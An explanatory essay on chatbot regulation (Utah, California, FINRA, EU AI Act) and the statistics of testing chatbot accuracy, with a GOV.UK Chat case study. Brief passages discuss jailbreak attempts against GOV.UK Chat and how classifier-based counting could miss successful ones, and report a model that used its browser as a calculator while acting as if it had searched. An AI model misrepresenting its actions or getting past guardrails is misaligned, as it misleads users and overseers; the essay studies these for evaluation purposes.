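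The comparison appears in the written policy that HB 452 describes. According to the Utah Code, as published by Counsel Stack, the policy must explain how the supplier tests the chatbot before launch and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses "no greater risk" to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist. A supplier does not generally need such a policy to launch, but it gains a legal defence if it keeps and follows one, files it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection and meets the other requirements. Mondaq describes this as a defence to violations of HB 452, whereas MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* says it protects against liability under the state's licensing laws. The provision is in the part of the code that covers the licensing of mental health professionals, which supports MultiState's reading.

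A supplier could measure compliance with the standard in several ways. Suppose one in 10,000 therapy sessions causes serious harm, and the rate is the same for chatbot conversations. If a client has 25 sessions a year and a chatbot user has 200 conversations, the client's yearly risk is about 0.25% and the user's is about 2%. The chatbot therefore meets the standard if harm is measured per conversation, but not if it is measured per person. The supplier also needs a harm rate for human therapists, which the code does not provide. The standard also doesn't account for people who would otherwise have no therapist.

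California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services, and must publish details of it. If a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. From July 2027, operators will report their number of crisis referrals to the state each year. A rise in that number will be hard to interpret because it could mean better detection or more users in distress. The law does not specify how often the protocol must work, but injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

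### Investment advice and approval in advance

FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms under government supervision, has required human approval of many customer messages since long before LLMs. Its Rule 2210 defines a written message to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days as a "retail communication". A registered principal (a qualified supervisor at the firm) must normally approve it before use. The main exceptions are posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. A message to 25 or fewer retail customers is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise under written procedures but need not check in advance.

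FINRA says a chatbot's messages can be correspondence or retail communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. RumbergerKirk's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks* concludes that an individual chat is probably correspondence, while a standard answer that reaches more than 25 investors is probably a retail communication. On this reading, a principal has to approve a template explaining a fund to 1,000 customers, but if a model writes each customer a different explanation, each may go out without approval. The distinction made more sense when a person had to write every letter. In its answers, FINRA does not say how similar two generated replies must be to count as one communication.

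FINRA's standards for content are stricter. They require every message to be fair and balanced, and they forbid any false or misleading claim, whether a person or a model wrote it. A firm may link to further information, but a link does not correct a statement that is misleading on its face. A broker therefore could not defend such a statement by pointing to a link to the correct page, as Air Canada tried to do with its bereavement policy. Regulation Best Interest, a separate federal rule, also applies if a chatbot recommends a security to a retail customer.

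In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the general requirement for advance approval of retail communications. *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) would let each firm decide, in written procedures, which communications a principal must review first. The firm would consider factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message makes a recommendation and whether it appears tailored to an individual. It would have to train staff, monitor the messages it did not review beforehand and keep evidence for FINRA. Comments closed on 11 September, and the existing rule applies until a change takes effect.

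The notice also contains rare evidence of how well human approval works. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA reviewed 177,399 retail communications filed by firms, each of which a principal had to approve before filing. FINRA found that 10% of those filed after first use, and 24% of those filed before it, broke its standards. Among filings from firms in their first year, 69% did. These rates do not describe all broker messages, because firms must file only certain kinds, and the notice does not separate missing disclosures from dangerous falsehoods. They do show that a supervisor's approval is weak evidence of accuracy. A "no worse than a human" threshold could therefore be weak too, since a model that broke the rules in one message out of ten could still meet it.

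Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs supervised trials through its AI Live Testing programme, which opened for applications in September 2025. Firms that are ready to use an AI system work with FCA staff and a technical partner on how to assess and monitor it. The first group included the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Participation is voluntary, and the programme has no common pass mark. Firms remain subject to existing rules, including the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A firm therefore has to show what happened to its customers, which an accuracy score alone would not do.

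### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a readiness criterion. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and AI in certain products that EU safety law already covers, but not an airline chatbot that explains fares.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider chooses the metrics and thresholds, and the word "probabilistic" allows for some failures. The article does not set a confidence level or an acceptable failure rate. Two lenders could therefore set limits of 5% and 0.5% for the same error, and a regulator who objected to the 5% limit would have to argue that it was inappropriate for the system's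 purpose.

Article 15 also requires the system to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, including against people who try to manipulate its outputs. The instructions must include the system's level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The provider must also keep technical documentation that authorities can inspect. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance, but products covered by safety law often need an outside assessor.

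No provider has to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The regulation delayed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus did not postpone the duty that affects most chatbots. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The imaginary airline would have to do this for its European customers. Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, sound and video. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications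 regulator, AKOS, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Neither duty requires a chatbot's answers to be accurate.

### Should the law set a number?

American law already sets numerical thresholds for some medical devices. For one class of continuous glucose monitor, FDA regulations divide readings into ranges and set a minimum accuracy for each. For readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, for example, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a comparison blood measurement. Makers know these thresholds before they test and cannot choose easier ones after a disappointing result.

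Developers of generative devices lack that certainty. At the FDA's 2025 meeting, the head of CooperSoft, a small digital health company, asked for clearer evidence requirements because the present process is costly and hard to predict. Fixed numbers would also prevent a company from complying by choosing a limit its product already meets, as in the case of the two lenders. If the regulator also provided a common test, it could compare products directly, an idea Innolitics welcomes.

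The glucose rule works because a blood measurement supplies the right answer. No such measurement exists for a conversation about depression, so a model's score depends on who wrote the questions and who graded the replies. To make a 2% limit meaningful, a law would have to specify both, and also limit how often the model refuses questions it should answer. A published set of questions can end up in a model's training data, a danger the FDA recognises in its discussion paper.

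A single number for all chatbots would also be open to IMDA's objection that the tolerable amount of error depends on the service. Numbers written into law become outdated, too. FINRA's limit of 25 recipients, for example, is less suitable now that a model can write a separate message to every customer.

These objections are weaker for narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as calculating a dose or reporting an account balance. For those tasks, a regulator could set a limit much as the FDA did for glucose monitors. For open conversation, a law could let the company set the limit but require independent graders, a stated level of confidence and published results. Article 9 does only part of this. The table sorts the current rules by what they require.

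| Approach | Rule | What the organisation must show, and to whom | When | Error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Illinois therapy law | Test results cannot justify AI therapy; a licensed professional must provide it | Since August 2025 | None |
| Prior approval | FDA device review | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, or of equivalence to an existing device, to the FDA | Before launch, unless exempt | None for chatbots |
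| Prior approval | FINRA Rule 2210, for most retail communications | Compliance with content standards, to a principal at the firm | Before use | No false or misleading claims |
| Comparative standard | Utah HB 452, as part of a legal defence | Testing for no greater risk than a licensed therapist, in a policy filed with the state | Before launch and regularly after | None |
| Self-set threshold | EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Results against the provider's own thresholds, in documentation open to authorities | Before release, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Chosen by the provider |
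| Disclosure duty | EU AI Act, Article 50 | That the system is AI, to users | In use, since August 2026 | None |
| Disclosure duty | California SB 243, which also requires a crisis protocol | That the chatbot is AI, to users who could be misled; details of the protocol, to the public | In use, since January 2026 | None |

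## How many tests a threshold needs

A company that sets its own error limit still has to show that its chatbot meets it. Any test covers only a small sample of the questions the public will ask, so a chatbot that makes no errors in testing may be very reliable or just lucky. The company can use basic probability to calculate how many error-free answers it needs before luck becomes an implausible explanation.

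### From a clean test to an upper bound

As with hard gates, a chatbot is less likely to pass a longer test by luck. If the imaginary airline's chatbot answers 1% of fare questions wrongly, it has a 0.99 chance of answering one randomly chosen question correctly and a 0.99^n chance of answering n questions all correctly. At 299 questions, that chance falls just below 5%, so testers conventionally treat 299 correct answers out of 299 as enough to rule out an error rate of 1%.

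The multiplication works only if the tests are independent, meaning that one result reveals nothing about the next. If the unknown failure rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. It takes 299 clean tests to support a failure rate below 1%, and 2,995 to support one below 0.1%, the airline's limit for fare answers that contradict its policy.

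The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the limit, no more than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It is not the probability that this particular chatbot is below the limit, which also depends on how likely that seemed before the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result should shift that earlier belief. A run of 520 clean results is about 14 times as likely if the harm rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%. A clean test of that size therefore provides good evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones.

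### When some tests fail

If a test produces k failures, the bound is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. Statisticians call this exact version the Clopper–Pearson bound. For one failure in 299 tests, the calculation adds the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)^299 + 299 × p × (1 − p)^298 = 0.05

The solution is about 1.6%, so a single failure is enough to exceed the 1% limit. The airline needs a longer test to allow for failures.

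| Failures allowed | Tests needed for a 2% limit | Tests needed for a 1% limit | Tests needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 236 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 523 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

The airline has to choose a row before it starts testing. Suppose it plans 299 tests, sees one failure, and then runs another 174 to try to meet the 473-test rule. With a true failure rate of 1%, this second chance raises the probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

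### Passing a bad system and failing a good one

A gate is a rule that passes or fails a system. It can wrongly pass a system whose failure rate is too high, or wrongly fail one whose rate is acceptable. The 95% confidence level limits only the first error. The table shows how often three gates, all designed for a 1% limit, would pass systems with different failure rates.

| Gate | True rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
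|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 299 tests | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| At most 5 failures in 1,049 tests | 5% | 57% | 99.9% |
| At most 12 failures in 1,941 tests | 5% | 82% | Over 99.9% |

The shortest test would block a chatbot 78% of the time if its failure rate were half the permitted rate, and about a quarter of the time if it were a tenth of the permitted rate. A team that knows its chatbot is good may then decide the gate is unreasonable and waive it. The longest test largely avoids this problem, but at three minutes per reply it takes a reviewer about 97 hours instead of 15. The same trade-off applies to gates that count how often doctors agree with an AI, as in Utah's prescription pilots.

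Requiring a system to pass several gates makes a good system more likely to be rejected. If a good chatbot has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent gates, it has only about a 60% chance of passing them all. Extra gates don't make it easier for a bad system to get through, because it still has to pass the gate it should fail.

### The 508 blocked jailbreaks

GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions using guidance from the British government's website. In two pilots, users asked it about 26,500 questions. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that these pilots included 508 jailbreak attempts and that the guardrails stopped all of them.

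For 508 attempts with no successes, the formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/508), or about 0.6%, which is roughly one success in 170 attempts. If each attempt was a single question, attempts made up about 1.9% of the traffic. At the same share, a million questions would include about 19,000 attempts, and about 110 would succeed if the success rate were at the upper bound. The pilots therefore don't rule out many successful jailbreaks in a large service, even if future attempts resemble the 508.

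There is little reason to expect the 508 attempts to resemble future attacks. They were neither a random sample of those attacks nor the best efforts of a determined attacker, who could try new methods or repeat an attack many times. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that rigorous internal testing had already produced jailbreaks, and that a typical user was highly unlikely to see one. An official record of the system, the Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, describes later tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and by security testers. Both found the system resilient overall but warned that nobody could guarantee that every attempt would fail.

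The method of counting could also have hidden successful attacks. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a check in which an LLM labels a user's question as a jailbreak attempt or lets it through. The developers did not explain in the published results how they arrived at 508. If they counted the questions that this check caught, the total would leave out any attack that got past it, and a 100% success rate would be partly a result of how they counted.

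### Tests that are not independent

The 508 attempts were probably not independent either, since someone who tries one jailbreak may well try several similar ones. Ordinary test questions have the same problem. If the airline's bereavement page is out of date, ten questions about bereavement fares may all get wrong answers, and the failures after the first add little information.

The usual adjustment is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work on surveys by Kish in 1965. For groups of m questions, it is:

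design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here r is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The formula comes from adding up variances. If each result has variance v, the total for m unrelated results has variance mv. Correlation adds rv for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r.

Suppose the airline asks 1,000 questions in 100 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the questions are equivalent to about 1,000 ÷ 2.8, or 357, independent ones. A clean result then supports a limit of about 0.84% instead of 0.3%. If the airline wrote 500 groups of two instead, the questions would be equivalent to about 833 independent ones. Adding new topics is therefore more useful than adding variants of old ones. Repeats of the same question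 also form a group.

Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined MGSM, which asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. Accounting for the correlation between versions of the same question made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty in the average score, 1.88 times as large. That implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28. For DROP, a test with many questions about each passage of text, the standard error tripled, so the questions gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions.

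The effective number of tests is an approximation that depends on the quantity being estimated. In an experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were worth about 217 independent observations for estimating a median but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. If every result is the same, as in a clean test, testers cannot estimate r from the results. They have to either take r from an earlier test or count each group as a single test that fails if any of its questions fails. The second method needs no assumption about r, but the airline's 100 clean groups would then support a limit of only about 3%.

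Suppose the 508 attempts on GOV.UK Chat came from about 50 people making ten attempts each, with a correlation of 0.2 between attempts by the same person. The 508 attempts would then be equivalent to about 181 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.6% to 1.6%.

### When a language model grades the answers

Reading thousands of replies is slow, so many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes using such judges alongside expert reviews. Judges make mistakes, and when real failures are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of good answers can produce more false alarms than there are real failures.

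Suppose the airline's chatbot has a true failure rate of 2%, and its judge flags 80% of failures and 3% of good answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the judge flags 160 of the 200 failures and 294 of the 9,800 good answers. That is 454 flagged answers, or about 4.5%, and nearly two-thirds of them are good. This judge would flag about 3% of even a perfect chatbot's answers, so the chatbot would fail a 2% limit.

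If the airline knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this case, (4.54% − 3%) ÷ (80% − 3%) gives 2%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge makes low failure rates look higher and high ones look lower. For the airline's judge, the switch happens at a true failure rate of about 13%. The judge also makes improvements look smaller. If the airline cut its failure rate from 2% to 1%, the flagged rate would fall only from 4.5% to 3.8%.

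The airline has to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also graded, which adds uncertainty. Suppose people grade 500 good answers and 100 failures, and the judge performs exactly as described. With the method of Lee and colleagues, the 95% interval for the true failure rate is 0% to about 3.8%, even with 10,000 judged answers. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. If people graded 5,000 good answers instead, the interval would narrow to about 1.2% to 2.9%. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of answer needs more human grades.

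With too few human grades, the correction can give impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three human-labelled examples of one kind for a set of films, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. A low flagged rate can cause the same problem even with more labels. The judge in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) caught 87% of the cases it was looking for and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the others. Whenever it flagged less than 3.2% overall, the researchers had to set the corrected rate to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when a judge barely separates good answers from bad. If a judge flags 40% of failures and 30% of good answers, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

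The correction also assumes that the judge errs as often on the new answers as on the ones people graded. The airline can avoid this assumption by having people check every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. In the example, they would confirm 160 failures among the 454 flagged answers. If they then found four failures in a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers, the exact upper bound would be about 87 failures among all 9,546. After 1,454 human checks, the airline could report an upper bound of about 247 failures in its 10,000 answers, or 2.5%.

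### Failures too rare to count

The airline's limit for wrong answers about medical oxygen is one in 12,000. Supporting that limit would take about 36,000 tests without a wrong answer, which is as many real questions as the airline gets in six years. A limit of one in a million would take about three million such tests.

Targeted tests reduce the waste. Only about five in a random sample of 10,000 conversations would involve oxygen, so the airline can write or collect more oxygen questions and test those separately. It then weights each topic by its share of real traffic to estimate the failure rate of the whole service. Suppose it tests 1,000 oxygen questions and 1,000 others, and finds ten failures, all about oxygen. Because oxygen makes up only 0.05% of conversations, those failures add just 0.0005 percentage points to the overall rate. However, the failure rate on the other questions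 could still be 0.3%, even though none of them failed in the test. Targeting helps with dangers the airline has identified, but does little to rule out others.

Replaying real conversations can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model write the next reply. The resulting forecasts of how often a model would misbehave were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had run a search. The paper attributes most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. Replay can also miss rare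 failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often. To estimate how rare such replies are in the original model, they weight each one by how much less likely that model was to write it. If 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and each was 500 times less likely in the original, the estimate is 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and relies on an LLM judge. It also estimates the risk for particular prompts, and the researchers found that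 an innocent rewording could change that risk by several orders of magnitude.

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests an alternative on models trained to write more secure code. In one example, 2,000 attempts typically produced no insecure code, which gave an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of the rate itself. ALE reverses the change that the security training made to the model's token probabilities, then pushes further in the same direction until insecure code becomes common. From about 1,000 graded outputs, it calculates how quickly the failure rate changes as the reversal gets stronger, and extends that trend back to the trained model.

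Of 41 ALE estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured failure rates, some of which were as low as a few in 100,000. One of the misses was about eight times too low and another five times too high. The method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line between the altered model and the original. It also needs token probabilities from both versions of the model, which an airline that rents its model may not have. So far the evidence comes from short pieces of code written by versions of a single model.

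In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate the probability that each test prompt will produce a harmful reply, even if it hasn't done so. They then fit a trend to the ten riskiest prompts and extend it to predict the risk of the riskiest prompt in a set up to 1,000 times as large. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. This method assumes that real prompts resemble the test prompts, that risk keeps rising along the same trend, and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

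None of these estimates comes with the guarantee of an ordinary confidence bound. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that an estimate that is too low can hide a real danger, while one that is too high can cause a false alarm or waste effort. If estimates are usually within a factor of three of the true rate, an airline with a limit of one in 12,000 could leave a margin for error by requiring an estimate below one in 36,000. That margin would not have covered ALE's eightfold underestimate or OpenAI's 21-fold one.

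## Testing whether answers are correct, complete and consistent

Testers have to define failure before they can measure how often it happens. A free-text answer can be false, but it can also be true and leave out a crucial condition. The system may answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, and users can misread even a good answer. The GOV.UK Chat team encountered most of these problems and has published a good deal about how it tested for them.

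### The 2023 prototype

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built its first chatbot prototype in July 2023. Software retrieved pages from the site and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 composed an answer from them, according to GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). GDS tested the prototype in five phases. The first three were internal and included red teaming by colleagues from across government. A dozen users tried the chatbot in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 users to the fifth.

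Experts assessed a sample of the answers for accuracy and completeness. GDS gave no scores, but concluded that the answers fell short of the standard needed for a site like GOV.UK. Some pages were too long for the system to handle, so it could not answer questions about them. It also hallucinated a few times, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

Users were happier with the responses than the experts were. Of the 157 who answered a survey, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Some dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. Direct output is therefore a particular problem for a well-trusted organisation, because its users are less likely to check what they read.

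The Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly. Others thought that information from GOV.UK could not be wrong, or that they would notice if it was. Warnings on the start page, and then on a separate page before it, did not work well enough. GDS replaced them with a series of timed messages that end with a choice between "I understand" and "tell me more". It also put links under each answer to the pages the model had used, so that people could check the answer.

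After these changes, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could give inaccurate information. This was a much higher share than in earlier tests, although GDS had asked the question differently then. About one in five still did not understand the warning, and those who did understand it did not necessarily open the links.

### Six criteria

The Government Digital Service (GDS) then defined what it wanted to improve, listing six criteria. The table applies them to one reply from the imaginary airline's chatbot. A customer writes, "My grandmother has died and I fly tonight. How do I get the reduced fare?" The chatbot replies, "Grandchildren qualify for our bereavement fare. Fill in this form and attach the death certificate." The reply is true but omits that the customer has to apply before travelling.

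| Criterion | What GDS requires | The airline's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved guidance | Passes |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | Passes |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with the source | Passes |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | Fails |
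| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | One reply cannot settle it |
| Reputational safety | The answer is not inappropriate or embarrassing | Passes |

Suppose a reply is accurate but omits that a form must be filled in before the flight. A customer who fills it in afterwards loses as much money as one who received a false answer, yet the reply would get a perfect score on a test that measures only groundedness.

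Completeness also takes more work to measure than groundedness, which a reviewer can check by comparing the reply with the retrieved pages. Someone who knows the subject has to decide what a good answer must contain, preferably before seeing the reply. The airline's list for this question might have four items: who qualifies, which documents to send, where to find the form and when to apply. The reply covers three, but a score of 75% would be misleading because the missing item is the one that costs money. It would be better to mark some items as essential and fail any reply that omits one. A length limit is also useful, since a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect score by copying out the whole page.

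### Three kinds of evaluation

GDS measured its chatbot against its criteria in three ways. Automated tests compared each new version's answers with reference answers and used LLM judges, whose errors need correcting. Separate measures covered the document search and the component that sorts questions by type. Content designers and subject experts, some from other departments, read real conversations to find problems the automated scores missed. Once the chatbot was in use, software monitored it and flagged possible problems for people to review.

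Each new version of the chatbot had to improve on at least one criterion without getting worse on another. GDS split long pages into coherent sections, gave more weight to current and authoritative documents, and told the model to cite the guidance it used. It avoided fixes for particular questions because the chatbot covers hundreds of thousands of pages and every improvement had to work across all of them. Avoiding such fixes also keeps the team from tuning the chatbot to the test questions.

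### The two pilots

In the first of two public pilots, which ran on the web, 10,136 users asked 23,838 questions. GDS staff scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, analysed 576 surveys and watched 99 people attempt five timed tasks each. Fifteen others kept a diary for a week of how they used the chatbot. The second pilot put the chatbot into a test version of the GOV.UK phone app. In four weeks, 641 people asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the chatbot's scope.

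In the web pilot, some people got no answer because the chatbot could not confidently answer their question as they had phrased it. The Government Digital Service (GDS) then let it ask a clarifying question first. By March 2026 it was answering 88% of in-scope questions, and its accuracy had risen from 76%, the earliest benchmark, to 90% across all topics. GDS attributes the rise in accuracy to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models. By then the chatbot had moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude.

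In the app pilot, 73% of those surveyed found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied, almost the same as in 2023. The comparison is rough because the surveys differed and GDS lists only 45 responses for the app pilot. With so few responses, the true share of users who found it useful could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. Neither survey supports using satisfaction as a substitute for accuracy. Users who receive a fluent answer with a condition missing have no reason to be dissatisfied until they discover the omission.

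The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so it could watch how people used it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the recent pilot, but gives no score. The outside checks it mentions covered safety, not the accuracy of ordinary answers, so the public evidence on accuracy comes from GDS, which built the chatbot.

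### What 90% accuracy meant

GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. An answer that covered only part of a question therefore failed, and GDS says this was often the reason for a failure. If a chatbot scores 90% on this definition, some of the 10% of answers that failed may contain nothing false. Another organisation that counted only false statements might report 97% for the same answers, so two chatbots' scores are comparable only if the graders used the same definition.

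The 90% also has to be read with the 88%. If the accuracy score applies to questions that the chatbot answered, then out of 1,000 in-scope questions:

- 120 get no answer;
- 792 get an accurate answer;
- 88 get an answer that falls short of the standard.

About 79% of questions get a fully satisfactory answer. A minimum accuracy score, like a hard gate, needs an accompanying limit on refusals.

Random error in the score is a smaller worry. If GDS calculated the 90% from the roughly 1,180 answered questions in its app review, the 95% interval would be about 88% to 92%. Allowing for multiple questions from the same user would widen this only a little, since the review covered about two questions per person. GDS's posts give no scores for separate topics, which is a more serious gap.

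Some of the 88 unsatisfactory answers are more dangerous than others. GDS designed the chatbot to give a partial answer that points to the nearest guidance when GOV.UK does not contain a complete one. It considers a partial answer with clearly stated limits better than a misleading one. Users who can see that an answer is incomplete know to keep looking, but if it leaves out a condition without any sign of the gap, they will probably stop there. GDS's score could count both kinds of answer as inaccurate. If 70 of the 88 answers made the gap clear, 18 questions in 1,000 would get an answer that could mislead. If only 20 did, 68 would. GDS's posts do not give this split, although it would be more informative than a one-point rise in the accuracy score.

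### Was 90% enough to launch?

GDS writes that the results gave it confidence to open up access, but none of its posts about the pilots and the launch gives a minimum score that the chatbot had to reach. As with Alaska's court chatbot, outsiders therefore have no threshold to compare the score with.

There is a reasonable argument for launching anyway. GDS applied a strict definition, so many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than invented ones. Users can follow the links to the official guidance before they act, and people who don't use GOV.UK Chat may not read that guidance instead. Figures from the regulator Ofcom, cited by GDS, suggest that three-quarters of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. Broome (2026), in *How we’re preventing AI misinformation at DBT*, quotes an example from officials at the Department for Business and Trade, in which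 Google's AI overview put the cost of setting up a UK charity at £40 by post or £13 online. The officials compared this with the fees for incorporating a company, which have been £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February 2026. The example shows what some people read when they search for official information, though it does not give an error rate.

GDS also says that its chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. It does not name the assistants or publish their scores, so the claim is not enough to show that the chatbot meets a "no worse than the alternative" threshold. GDS's definition of accuracy may also favour its own chatbot, because an assistant not designed to meet GOV.UK's content standards could fail them while getting the facts right.

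It would be more useful to compare the chatbot with the site's search and menus, or its answers with those of the staff who answer departments' phones. GDS said in 2024 that it had not made the first comparison, because its existing measures were unsuitable. Its posts do not include the second either, although some users said that the chatbot saved them a call.

The main argument against launching at 90% is that omissions can do as much harm as falsehoods, as with the bereavement form. When the consumer group Which? asked several consumer assistants about travel rights, Microsoft's Copilot replied that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed. That is true only under certain conditions, which the answer left out. ChatGPT said travel insurance was compulsory for visits to the Schengen area, but that applies only to people travelling on a visa, which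 UK residents don't need.

Links only partly protect users from incomplete answers, because users often have little reason to suspect that something is missing. Those who turned to the chatbot because the guidance was hard to follow may also struggle to check the answer against it. When GDS described these links in 2024, a commenter from Wirral Council asked whether it would be better to wait until models no longer hallucinated. GDS replied that accuracy had improved consistently since 2023 and that testing in the open would help it find weaknesses. This was a good answer for an experiment with invited users, but it is less convincing for a service open to everyone.

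More than 11 million people a week visited GOV.UK in 2024. If 1% of them each asked the chatbot one in-scope question, about 9,700 answers a week would fall short of the standard.

On this evidence, 90% looks defensible for questions where a user who gets an incomplete answer only has to ask again. It is much harder to defend for visas, tax and benefits, where one missing condition can make someone lose money or miss a deadline. GDS could have set a separate limit on those topics for omissions that the answer doesn't flag. It may have done so internally, but it reports only the overall score in its posts.

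### Right once or right every time

Reliability, the fifth of GDS's criteria, needs its own measure because an average can hide how errors are distributed. If a chatbot is right 98% of the time and each try is independent, its chance of being right ten times in a row is 0.98^10, or about 82%.

Two chatbots can both score 98% but differ in consistency. Suppose the first has a 2% chance of error each time it answers any question, while the second always gets the same 2% of questions wrong. If a tester asks each question ten times, the first chatbot will be right all ten times on about 82% of questions, and the second on 98%. A customer who asks ten different questions has about an 82% chance of getting ten right answers from either chatbot.

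The second chatbot is easier to repair. Testers need to ask each question only once to find out whether the chatbot gets it wrong, and they can then correct the source document or switch to a template. Until they do, everyone who asks that question gets the wrong answer. The first chatbot can give different answers to two customers in the same situation, and a test is unlikely to reveal it. A tester would have to ask one question 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 2% of replies.

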